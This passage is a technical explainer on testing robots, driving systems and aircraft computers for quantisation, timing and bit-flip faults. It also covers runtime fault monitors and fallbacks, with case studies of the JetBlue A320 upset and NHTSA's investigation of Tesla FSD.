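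When a run fails, developers can give the model the same recorded text perhaps 50 times without moving the robot. Even if the model chooses the dangerous command in only one of those replies, a robot that makes the same decision every second would issue it about once a minute.

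## Testing on the target hardware: precision, timing and bit errors

An agent that passes every repeated run on a workstation can still choose a different action on the robot's own computer. That computer may store the model's weights less precisely, finish calculations later, or have a memory bit that flips from 0 to 1. These problems can occur while every sensor works, but they matter more when the sensor data are already bad, because the agent then has less margin for error.

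### Rounding a model to 8-bit integers

Developers usually train a network with 16- or 32-bit numbers. To make it smaller and faster, they often convert it to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation. A common method replaces each weight w with

q = round(w ÷ s),

where q is an integer from −127 to 127. The device then calculates with s × q instead of w. The step size s is usually the largest weight in a group divided by 127, so one large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others.

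Suppose the last layer of a robot's network receives two numbers, x₁ for signs of an obstacle and x₂ for signs of clear floor. It computes 0.70x₁ − 0.50x₂, and the robot brakes if the result is above zero. If the largest weight in the layer is 3.81, then the step size s is 0.03. The weight 0.70 rounds to 23 steps, or 0.69, and 0.50 rounds to 17 steps, or 0.51.

| Image of the same obstacle | x₁ | x₂ | Original score | 8-bit score |
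|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.430 (brakes) | 0.417 (brakes) |
| Foggy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.005 (brakes) | −0.007 (drives on) |

Rounding lowered both scores by about the same amount. It changed the decision only in fog, which had already brought the score close to zero.

Engineers often quantise the values that pass between layers too, and they set the range of those values by running sample images through the network. If the samples are all ordinary, glare may produce values outside the range, which the device clips to the nearest limit, so a value of 9.0 becomes 4.0 if the range ends at 4.0. Adding faulty images to the samples widens the range and reduces this clipping, but it also widens the gaps between the values the device can represent, which makes it less precise on ordinary images.

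Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared original and quantised networks on image and text data. They disagreed more often on data that differed from the training set, whether naturally or through artificial changes. Many disagreements occurred where the network's two most likely answers had similar probabilities, as in the foggy example. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that compression can considerably change behaviour on a small share of images, many of them atypical or noisy, while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Both studies examined individual answers, so they don't show how often a disagreement would make a robot crash.

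Comparing accuracy alone would miss many of these changes. If each version is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, their accuracy is identical, but they may disagree on as many as 100 images. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same corrupted inputs, count the disagreements, and check each one against the written requirement, since the 8-bit version is sometimes the correct one.

For a policy that outputs movements, the size of the difference also matters. The cosine similarities that Xu and colleagues measured mean that the original and compressed action vectors differed by an angle of up to about 22 degrees with 4-bit weights, but less than 4 degrees with 8-bit weights.

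Two computers can also get different results at the same precision if they add numbers in a different order. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice has no effect, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the split varies between processors. Most use a wider format for the running total, which makes the differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

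### Deadlines, heat and shared memory

The braking robot from earlier examples, which drives at 1 m/s, has 0.2 metres to spare if it decides instantly. Suppose it gets its distances from a network that receives ten camera images a second. Every 0.1 seconds of computing uses up 0.1 metres of that margin, and so does every frozen image.

| Condition | Time per decision (s) | Margin (m) | Margin with one frozen image (m) |
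|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Device, cool | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Device, hot, at half speed | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Device, hot, also recording video | 0.12 | 0.08 at best | −0.02 at best |

This robot would pass a test with a frozen image on the workstation and could pass a timing test on the hot device with a working camera, but it fails when the image freezes while the device is hot. Testers therefore need to inject sensor faults while the device is under its heaviest realistic load.

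The margins in the last row are the best case because the device takes 0.12 seconds to process each image but receives a new one every 0.1 seconds. If the software queues the images, each one waits 0.02 seconds longer than the one before. An image taken after ten seconds of driving is more than two seconds old when the robot acts on it, and by then the robot has hit the obstacle. If the software discards old images and always takes the newest, the delay stays between 0.12 and 0.24 seconds. The margin is then between 0.08 and −0.04 metres, depending on when the decisive image arrives.

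A camera timeout would miss both problems, so the software has to compare the time the camera took the image with the time the command goes out.

Most embedded processors lower their clock speed when they get too hot (thermal throttling), which slows the device. A short test on an open bench can finish before this happens. For a realistic result, testers should put the computer in its closed housing, at the highest air temperature in the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is specified to operate), and run it until its temperature stops rising. They should also record the clock speed and power mode, since a later change to either can invalidate the result.

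Programs can also slow each other down, which is called contention. On a Jetson, the main processor and the graphics processor share the same memory, so a video recorder can slow a neural network even if the recorder never uses the graphics processor.

Rare delays barely change the average decision time. Suppose one decision in 1,000 takes 0.3 seconds. A robot that makes ten decisions a second will have such a delay about every 100 seconds, but the delay is dangerous only if it falls on the decision to brake. That happens about once in 1,000 braking decisions, so a few dozen field tests would probably miss it. Testers can inject the delay at the braking decision and check whether the robot still has enough margin to stop.

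Testers also have to check whether the simulator's clock pauses until the driving software responds. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, can run this way. That makes runs easier to repeat, but it also means that a slow computer has no effect on the simulated car.

### Flipping bits with software

A bit error can come from a worn memory cell, an unstable supply voltage or a particle that deposits charge in a chip. Engineers call an error caused by a single particle a single-event upset. The effect of a bit error depends on which bit changes. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit weight can't change that much, but the change can still reverse a decision. With a step size of 0.01, the device stores 0.50 as 50, and flipping the top bit turns it into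 −78, which represents −0.78.

To inject a bit error, a tool pauses the software at a chosen instruction, flips one or more bits and lets the software continue. The tester then compares the run with an error-free one. The three main outcomes are that the error has no effect, the software crashes or hangs, or the software keeps running with a wrong value. The last is often the most dangerous, because a simple watchdog timer can detect that the software has stopped but not that it is sending the wrong steering angle.

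Most bit errors never change how the car drives. Jha and colleagues, who built the fault-selection tool DriveFI, trace an error through several stages. It has to change a software module's internal state, then the module's output, and then the command sent to the car. At each stage, the software may overwrite the wrong value or never use it. DriveFI therefore has two injectors. One flips bits in the graphics processor to show how often errors survive, and the other changes software variables directly to show what effect the surviving errors have. The second injector needs far fewer runs, but its results don't account for how likely a bit error is to produce the changed value.

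An injected error also has to last as long as a real one would in the same location. A wrong value in a register usually affects one calculation, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every decision until the software reloads the weight. *AVFI* (2019), a related tool from the same group, also injects "stuck-at" faults, in which a bit keeps the same value whatever the software writes to it. It records the time between an injection and the first traffic violation, which engineers can use to estimate how quickly a monitor would have to react.

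Some researchers search for the most harmful bits to flip instead of choosing them at random. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) does this for Supercombo, the neural network in the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot. The method uses recorded drives to find the network's 100 most critical weights, then selects bits in rounds, each time choosing the flip with the highest score for expected damage. It also looks for the most critical time to inject the error, since the same wrong output can be harmless on an empty straight road and dangerous in a bend. The researchers test the result with two flipped bits in 60-second closed-loop simulations in CARLA.

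A search like this shows engineers which weights to protect, but it can't give a failure rate. In a network of ten million equal-sized weights, a random bit flip would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one of the 100 selected weights, and two independent flips would have a 1 in ten billion chance of both hitting them. The result applies more directly to an attacker who can choose which bits to change.

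### Measuring error rates in a particle beam

Software injection shows what happens after a bit flips. To find out how often particles cause errors, testers put the chip in a beam of neutrons while it runs the program, and compare its outputs with the correct ones. They calculate a cross-section, which is the chip's effective target area for errors:

σ = number of errors ÷ neutrons per cm² received.

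Multiplying σ by the natural neutron flux, in neutrons per cm² per hour, gives the expected error rate in use. JESD89, a semiconductor industry standard, uses a reference flux of about 13 energetic neutrons per cm² per hour for New York at sea level. The flux is several hundred times as high at an airliner's cruising altitude.

Suppose a robot's computer receives 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm² in the beam and outputs 50 wrong commands. Dividing the commands by the neutrons per cm² gives a cross-section of 5 × 10⁻⁹ cm². At sea level, the computer would then output 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ wrong commands an hour, or one in about 15 million hours. With 300 times as many neutrons, it would output one in about 51,000 hours. An owner of one warehouse robot can ignore the sea-level rate, but a company running 10,000 robots day and night would see a wrong command about every two months.

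The beam gives the chip as many neutrons as it would receive in almost 88,000 years at sea level. But few laboratories have a suitable beam, and the test usually doesn't reveal which bit flipped. Software injection can identify the bit and repeat the error exactly, but it reaches only the parts of the chip that a program can access. It misses, for example, some of the internal logic that schedules instructions. Engineers therefore often use the beam to measure the error rate and software injection to find the cause and test a repair.

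Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit in a stored word. Testers should check whether error correction is switched on in the device and whether their injection tool bypasses it. If the tool changes a value after the hardware has checked it, the test shows what an uncorrected error would do, but makes such errors seem more frequent than they are.

### A driving test on a Jetson

*ADDT* (Yu, Yuan, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents a hardware-in-the-loop system for self-driving software. *FaultGene*, which shares two of its researchers, describes the set-up in detail. The CARLA simulator runs on a workstation and sends images over Ethernet to an Nvidia Jetson Xavier or Orin, which runs the driving software. The Jetson receives images from three or six cameras ten times a second and sends back driving commands 100 times a second. CARLA moves the simulated car in response, and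 the next images show the result.

The main driving system combines a neural network that builds a view of the surroundings, a small network that plans the path, and a conventional controller. The researchers also tested PilotNet, a simpler network that turns front-camera images directly into steering commands.

The system injects timing faults by delaying the timestamps of the camera images. An image delayed beyond the perception software's tolerance counts as a dropped frame. The table shows the percentage of missions that succeeded at different drop rates.

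| System and task | 1% dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part system, following a vehicle | 99.58 | 99.58 | 97.92 | 94.16 |
| Three-part system, tight turn | 100.00 | 99.58 | 96.25 | 88.75 |
| Three-part system, overtaking | 97.08 | 87.50 | 73.75 | 54.58 |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.16 | 90.33 |
| PilotNet, tight turn | 98.39 | 98.39 | 92.58 | 84.60 |

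The same fault harmed overtaking far more than following a vehicle, even though both tasks used the same computer and software. Every result for the three-part system matches a whole number of runs out of 240, so each probably comes from 240 runs. If so, the overtaking result at 10% is accurate to within about six percentage points, and chance can't explain the gap of almost 40 points between the two tasks.

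The overtaking figures also suggest that a single dropped frame can be enough to make the manoeuvre fail. Failures rose from 12.5% at a 2% drop rate to 45.4% at 10%, which is about what we would expect if each dropped frame added the same small risk. If a failure required two dropped frames in a row, nearly every run at 10% would have failed, because such pairs would be about 25 times as common as at 2%, assuming frames drop independently. In practice, frames often drop in bursts when a cable is loose or a processor is overloaded. The table doesn't show how the car would handle bursts at the same average drop rate.

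As with FADE's violation counts, some of the failed missions may have ended safely, for example with the car staying behind a slow lorry.

Overload can also delay images without any injected fault. Some driving software takes longer when a scene contains more objects, so a sensor fault that fills the scene with false objects could delay its decisions. Testers should measure decision times during perception faults as well as during normal driving.

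### Bit errors in perception, planning and control

The researchers also flipped bits in processor registers while the car was driving, using the tools LLFI for the main processor and NVBitFI for the graphics processor. They injected one, three or five errors into the perception, planning or control software. Errors in control did the most harm, followed by errors in planning and then perception. The difference was clearest in tight turns and overtaking.

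*FaultGene* attributes this order to the controller's direct link to the car's movements. That is plausible, because a perception error still has to pass through the planner and controller, and the result from the next image may replace it a tenth of a second later. This explanation also fits the earlier DriveFI result, in which the throttle command accounted for the largest share of critical faults.

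However, the order describes the harm done by a given number of errors, not the total risk from each part. A perception network usually takes up far more memory and computing time than a controller, so random errors hit it more often. Suppose that out of 10,000 random bit errors, 9,500 hit perception and 1% of those cause a failure, while 100 hit control and 20% of those cause a failure. Perception would then cause 95 failures and control 20. To decide where to add protection, engineers need to know both how many errors hit each part and what share of them cause failures. The controller is often still the better place to start, since running a small program twice and comparing the results takes little computing time.

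### How much time FaultGene saves

Writing fault tests for this kind of set-up by hand takes a lot of work, so *FaultGene* uses a language model with 14 billion parameters to write them. The model receives a working scenario and a description of the fault, its starting condition and severity. It then writes a new scenario in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes.

The researchers had the model write tests for 600 combinations of scenario and fault. They ran each test on the hardware and compared a video of it with a run that engineers had prepared by hand. If the two differed too much, or the test didn't work, the model received the differences as feedback and tried again. The researchers then trained the model on the corrected tests so that it could write new ones in a single attempt.

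On 200 combinations held out from training, 96% of the tests for the three-part system compiled, and 93% of those ran to the end. About 89% of the tests were therefore usable, up from 55% before training. For PilotNet, the share rose from about 53% to 85%.

The researchers' main claim is that FaultGene prepares tests 72 times faster than by hand. They get this figure by assuming that preparing one type of fault takes 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with the model. They estimated the 12 hours without a timed comparison. If an experienced engineer needed only two hours, FaultGene would be 12 times faster.

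Running the tests takes just as long with either method. For 1,000 runs and 20 types of fault, the estimate is:

| | By hand | FaultGene |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 240 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Set-up and runs, at 12 minutes each | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Total | 440 hours | 203.3 hours |

The whole campaign is therefore 2.16 times faster. With two hours of manual preparation per fault, it would be only 1.18 times faster. The estimate also leaves out the time spent on the hand-made reference runs, the corrections, the training and repeats of tests that don't run. FaultGene could still save a lot of time for a team that reuses the trained model on many campaigns, but a team that has to build the training set first may save no time on its first campaign.

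The generated tests seem good enough to identify weak manoeuvres, since overtaking was the most sensitive task in both the generated and manual sets. They are less suitable for estimating failure rates. With 10% of frames dropped, the success rate for overtaking was 62.33% in the generated tests and 54.58% in the manual ones, while at 1%, 2% and 5% the generated tests were slightly harder. During training, the researchers kept only tests in which the fault visibly degraded the driving, and the feedback could include a request for a more severe fault. A generator trained on such examples may produce few cases in which the car copes well.

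### The JetBlue A320 in October 2025

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the US accident investigators' account reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it (*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*).

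According to the BEA notice, the event likely happened during a switchover between the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's technicians used flight-recorder data to identify ELAC 2 as the cause and replaced it, according to a service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. A test of the system after the replacement found no further faults.

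On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis had shown that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It asked airlines to act immediately, and regulators made the action mandatory the same day. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that about 6,000 aircraft needed changes. Newer aircraft mostly needed a recent software update reversed, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US directive covered 2,007 aircraft, about 550 of which had an affected configuration.

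Regulators were more cautious than Airbus about the cause. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, calls a malfunction of the affected computer a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. EASA explains that it acted before anyone had established the cause because, in the worst case, the same malfunction could move the elevators enough to overstress the aircraft's structure. US investigators likewise describe a concern with the "ELAC software design" as a possible factor and say the investigation is ongoing.

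Sources disagree about whether the Sun was unusually active that day. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, describes solar radiation during the incident as elevated. University of Surrey researchers, quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, found only normal levels for that altitude and no solar event of concern. Their account deserves more weight because they used radiation data from that day, while ICAO's paper cites no measurements.

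But normal radiation levels don't rule out a bit error. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system constantly produce neutrons in the atmosphere, so a single-event upset can happen on a quiet day, though a solar storm makes one more likely. According to *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, the rate in aircraft memory could reach about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a storm in November 2025. At that rate, one megabyte would have an error about every 17 hours. Errors are rarer on quiet days, but with thousands of A320s flying every day, even a very rare error will eventually happen on one of them.

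The repair doesn't settle the question either. Airlines replaced the affected version of the computer, L104, with the earlier L103+ or another approved version. That would fix the problem whether L104 lacked some protection against corrupted data or had an ordinary software bug unrelated to radiation.

A hardware-in-the-loop test could help distinguish between these explanations. Engineers could run L103+ and L104 through the same simulated flight and inject the same bit errors into both at many moments before, during and after a switchover. If only L104 pitched the aircraft down, Airbus's explanation would be more convincing. If L104 did so without an injected error, a software bug would be the likelier cause. Even a clear result would show only what the computer can do, so investigators would still need evidence from the actual aircraft that a bit flipped on 30 October.

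## Testing fault detectors and fallback behaviour

Engineers can't prevent every sensor fault or bit error, so they add a monitor and a fallback. The monitor watches the machine as it runs and raises an alarm if it detects a problem, and then the fallback, a simpler behaviour, takes over. These safeguards can also fail. For example, the JetBlue A320 probably pitched down during a switchover between two computers that back each other up.

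### Four steps and a deadline

After a fault, the monitor has to detect the anomaly, the software has to decide that it matters, control has to pass to the fallback, and the fallback has to bring the machine to a safe state. The times add up:

t_detect + t_decide + t_switch + t_safe ≤ t_available.

ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval. This interval depends on the situation as well as the machine. The braking robot from earlier examples drives at 1 m/s, needs 0.5 metres to stop and must stay 0.3 metres from the obstacle, so it has to start braking by a true distance of 0.8 metres. If its rangefinder freezes at 2.0 metres, the first three steps can take up to 1.2 seconds, but if it freezes at 1.0 metre, they must finish within 0.2 seconds. A monitor that needs one second would pass a test at 2.0 metres, but the robot would hit the obstacle in a test at 1.0 metre.

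### What monitors watch

| Monitor | Example of an alarm | Example of a fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | the distance is negative | a reading frozen at 1.5 m |
| Consistency check | the distance stays the same while the wheels turn | a drift too slow to stand out |
| Disagreement between sensors | two rangefinders differ by more than 0.3 m | dust that affects both equally |
| Out-of-distribution score | the image is unlike the training images | a frozen image of an ordinary scene |
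| Behaviour check | the robot keeps swerving from side to side | a fault whose first visible effect is a collision |

Most machines need several of these monitors, because a single one may detect only some kinds of problem. *TERMon* (2026) describes a circuit that checks eight features of a neural network's calculations against the ranges they had on clean inputs. When corrupted weights harmed the network's output, the monitor raised an alarm on 66.5% to 100% of inputs, with an average of 88.1%. Harmless corruptions raised the alarm rate only slightly above that of a healthy network. But with a strict limit on false alarms, the monitor missed most out-of-distribution inputs. It could help protect a robot from bit errors, but the robot would need another way to detect unfamiliar conditions such as fog.

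### Scoring an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector reduces each input to a single number and raises an alarm if that number is too high. One common score is

D² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ) ÷ σᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is a feature of the new input, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that feature on normal data. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance for uncorrelated features. The full version also accounts for features that tend to rise and fall together.

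Suppose a robot's detector uses two features of each camera image. Normal images have 400 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and a brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 20. A foggy image has 250 edges and a brightness of 150, so

D² = (−3)² + 1.5² = 11.25.

Engineers set the threshold by running the detector on clean recordings that they did not use to build it and choosing a value that only a small share of the scores exceed. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, 1% of clean images score above 9.2, and a threshold of 9.2 flags the foggy image. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% requires a threshold of 13.8, at which the detector misses the fog.

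The clean recordings must cover all the conditions in which the robot is supposed to work, or the detector may raise an alarm every evening when the light fades. Short samples from many days and places are more useful than one continuous recording. At ten frames a second, ten thousand consecutive images cover less than 17 minutes of driving, and neighbouring frames are almost identical.

A good threshold can't make up for poor features. An image of an overturned pallet in a well-lit corridor may have ordinary brightness and an ordinary number of edges, and so get a low score. Many detectors take their features from inside a neural network. These features capture more of the scene, but the detector can still miss anything they don't reflect.

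The threshold also stops being valid when the surrounding software changes. If an update makes every image 20 units brighter, the false-alarm rate in this example rises from 1% to about 4%, although nothing is wrong with the camera. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) therefore recommends storing thresholds, preprocessing constants and quantisation settings under the same version number as the model. It also recommends logging how often the device rejects inputs in the field, because ageing sensors can shift the data gradually.

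### Delay and memory on edge hardware

Many detectors are small and fast enough for an edge device. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a network with about 560,000 parameters for detecting abnormal train door movements. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the network took an average of 4.98 milliseconds per door cycle and a maximum of 8.92, and it used less than 34 megabytes of graphics memory at its peak.

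However, a door cycle lasts several seconds. If the network can score a cycle only once it is complete, as the per-cycle timing suggests, it can't raise an alarm for a fault in the first second until several seconds later. That is soon enough to schedule a repair but too late to stop a door from closing on a passenger.

*TERMon* misses some fog, but its delay is much shorter because it runs in dedicated hardware. The prototype uses 3,733 lookup tables, which are the basic logic blocks of a reconfigurable chip. Each check needs two clock cycles, which would take 20 nanoseconds at 100 megahertz.

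Published delays are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Lightweight Multi-Scale Anomaly Detection for Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) includes the time needed to copy data to and from the graphics processor. It also reports the minimum, average and maximum delay, which is useful because two competing methods had fairly good minimum delays but much longer maximum ones. However, each model was run only ten times, so the test had about a 90% chance of missing a delay that affects one run in 100.

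*Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) used 1,000 images in a test on a Jetson Nano and switched off network time synchronisation so that clock corrections could not distort the results. But the images came from a memory card, so the test did not include any camera delay. Its memory figure is the total size of the model's stored values, so it cannot be compared with the peak memory use measured for the train doors.

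To check the deadline, testers need to measure the time from the first bad sensor reading to the actuator's response while all the device's other programs are running. They can do this on a hardware-in-the-loop rig by recording when they inject the fault and when the device sends the brake command.

### False alarms and late alarms

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises 360 false alarms an hour at ten frames a second. If the robot stopped for each one, it would stop every ten seconds on average, which is too often for warehouse work.

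The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. At 36,000 frames an hour and a 1% false-alarm rate, three consecutive false alarms would occur 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour, or about once every 28 hours, if errors were independent. They seldom are, because a patch of sunlight that confuses the detector in one frame is usually still there in the next. If the overall rate is still 1% but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, runs of three or more occur about 29 times an hour.

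| Rule for stopping | False stops per hour, independent errors | False stops per hour, errors in bursts | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 360 | 36 | none |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.04 | 29 | 0.2 s |

When false alarms come in bursts, waiting for three alarms before stopping prevents only about a fifth of the false stops. With or without bursts, waiting for the third alarm delays the stop by 0.2 seconds, which is the braking robot's whole margin.

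The delay is longer if the detector misses some faulty frames. If it has an 88.1% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others, it takes an average of 3.9 frames to get three alarms in a row. At 66.5%, it takes an average of 7.2 frames, so the third alarm comes about 0.6 seconds after the first bad frame. An intermittent fault that repeatedly corrupts two frames and leaves the next one intact never triggers the rule, even though two thirds of the frames are bad. A rule that requires three alarms among the last five frames would catch it.

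The robot could also brake at the first alarm and release the brakes if the next frame looks normal. That preserves its margin, but if errors are independent, it would brake unnecessarily every ten seconds on average. Alternatively, the robot could drive more slowly from the start, since at 0.8 m/s it can tolerate four frozen readings.

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how rare real faults are. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, even the rate of 0.036 false stops per hour means 36 false stops for every real fault. At 29 per hour there would be 29,000, and the operators would soon switch the monitor off.

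False alarms can also cause harm. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, an article in the US trucking magazine Land Line, describes an investigation into Freightliner trucks that braked with nothing in the way, some of them coming to a complete stop in the travel lane. NHTSA opened the investigation in May 2023 after 18 complaints, and it was still active at the time of the article.

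An average detection score counts an alarm after the crash as a success, and it can hide a type of fault that the detector never catches. Testers should instead report how often the machine reached its safe state in time for each type of fault, and the number of false stops per hour on long recordings of normal operation.

### The Simplex arrangement

A Simplex arrangement pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a learned policy, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module lets the complex controller control the machine as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and switches to the simple one before a safe takeover becomes impossible. Engineers then have to verify only the simple controller and the decision module.

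For the braking robot, the simple controller could just brake at 1 m/s². It can stop in time if

d ≥ 0.3 + v²/2,

where d is the distance in metres and v the speed in m/s. At 1 m/s, the limit is 0.8 metres. But if the decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, the complex controller could accelerate before the next check. With motors that can add 1 m/s², the robot could cover 0.105 metres in that time and reach 1.1 m/s, at which point it would need 0.905 metres. The module therefore has to switch once d falls below 1.01 metres.

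With stronger motors that can add 2 m/s², the limit rises to 1.13 metres. The module would then interrupt normal approaches, because the complex controller doesn't brake until 1.0 metre. Testers should therefore also count the switches in fault-free runs.

This protects the robot from a bad controller but not from a bad sensor. If the rangefinder freezes at 1.5 metres, the decision module also receives 1.5 metres, so it never switches. One solution is to subtract the distance the robot may have travelled since the measurement. A reading of 1.5 metres that is half a second old then counts as 1.0 metre, and the module switches in time. The correction fails if the driver software puts new timestamps on old readings, so the test suite should include that fault.

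### Testing the switch

Testers can trigger the fallback by forcing an alarm or by injecting a sensor fault. Forcing an alarm tests the fallback even if the detector is poor, and testers can repeat it at many speeds and positions and in different operating modes. Injecting a fault tests the detector and fallback together, including the delay between the fault and the response. Testers need both methods, because even a fallback that works well won't help if the detector never triggers it.

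Some problems appear only when the robot switches to the simple fallback controller. That controller may have been idle since start-up and still hold an old position estimate, or it may take too long to start on a busy processor. The monitor may also have crashed. If it sends messages only when it detects a fault, a crash looks the same as normal operation. In a safer design, the monitor regularly sends an "all clear" message, and the robot switches to the fallback if the messages stop. Testers can check this by shutting down the monitor while the robot is driving.

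A system may also switch in and out of its fallback several times a second if the fog score alternates between, say, 9.0 and 9.4 around a threshold of 9.2. Engineers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for returning to normal operation, such as a score that stays below 7 for two seconds. To test it, they should slowly thicken the fog until the score crosses the threshold, thin it again, and inject intermittent faults. They should test the return as carefully as the alarm, because a system can detect a fault correctly and still trust the sensor again too soon. On the Qantas A330, the computers reacted correctly to the first spike, but 1.2 seconds later they accepted the next sample without checking it.

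### Fallbacks that make things worse

A fallback may need the sensor that has just failed. A warehouse robot that drives back to its charger when its rangefinder freezes will use the same rangefinder on the way. PX4's failsafe rules avoid this by checking which position estimates remain. Testers should run every fallback with each sensor disabled in turn, then disable parts that several sensors share, such as a power cable. They should also inject a second fault after the fallback has started.

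Stopping can be dangerous too. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that both crashes involved Teslas standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so it is unclear whether a fallback had stopped the cars.

The list of test locations should therefore include places where the machine must not stop, such as a motorway lane, a tunnel or a level crossing for a car, and a fire exit for a robot. For a drone, it should include water and crowds, where landing is dangerous. The simulation also has to continue after the machine stops, so that the tester can see later collisions, such as a lorry hitting the stationary car from behind ten seconds later.

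### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

In many cars the fallback is the driver, who needs time to notice the warning and react. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives drivers that time. FSD is a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust degrade the cameras' view.

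NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that such an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. The analysis is meant to assess whether the system can detect the degradation and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

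The agency's summary of the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. It mixes several kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Content |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's observation | in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash |
| Tesla's analysis | an updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it |
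| NHTSA's concern | FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly, and Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported |
| Not established | that FSD has a safety defect, or that an earlier alert would have prevented any of the crashes |

Tesla's estimate that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes doesn't show that it would have prevented them. The update could have alerted the driver earlier, but nobody knows whether the driver would have reacted. By the same estimate, it would have made no difference in the other six crashes. The nine crashes also can't show how often the detector fails, because the summary doesn't say how often it worked. NHTSA has since asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but to calculate a failure rate it would also need to know how much of that driving took place in fog, glare or dust.

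The timing of the alert matters as much as whether it appears. At 60 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 105 metres to stop. If the alert comes one second before the car would reach a stationary vehicle, only 27 metres remain. An accuracy score would count this as a detection, but the car would hit the vehicle before the driver began to brake.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and then disengage. It also requests the detector's thresholds and the numbers of correct, false and missed detections. Finally, it asks whether changes intended to reduce false braking made the detector miss more real problems, which is the trade-off in the fog example.

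A 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter warning makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking away may take longer to notice it. NHTSA has also asked Tesla why it made the change and for any studies of how it affected drivers.

Tesla's detailed response to these concerns is mostly confidential. In its quarterly report to the end of March, Tesla (2026) wrote that it routinely cooperates with investigations and that, to its knowledge, no agency had found wrongdoing in any ongoing investigation. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) repeats that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost a year later, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the technique or in which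 cars.

Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that publishing its answers would help competitors improve their technology. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one later answer has no public version. Outside engineers therefore can't check how Tesla arrived at three crashes out of nine.

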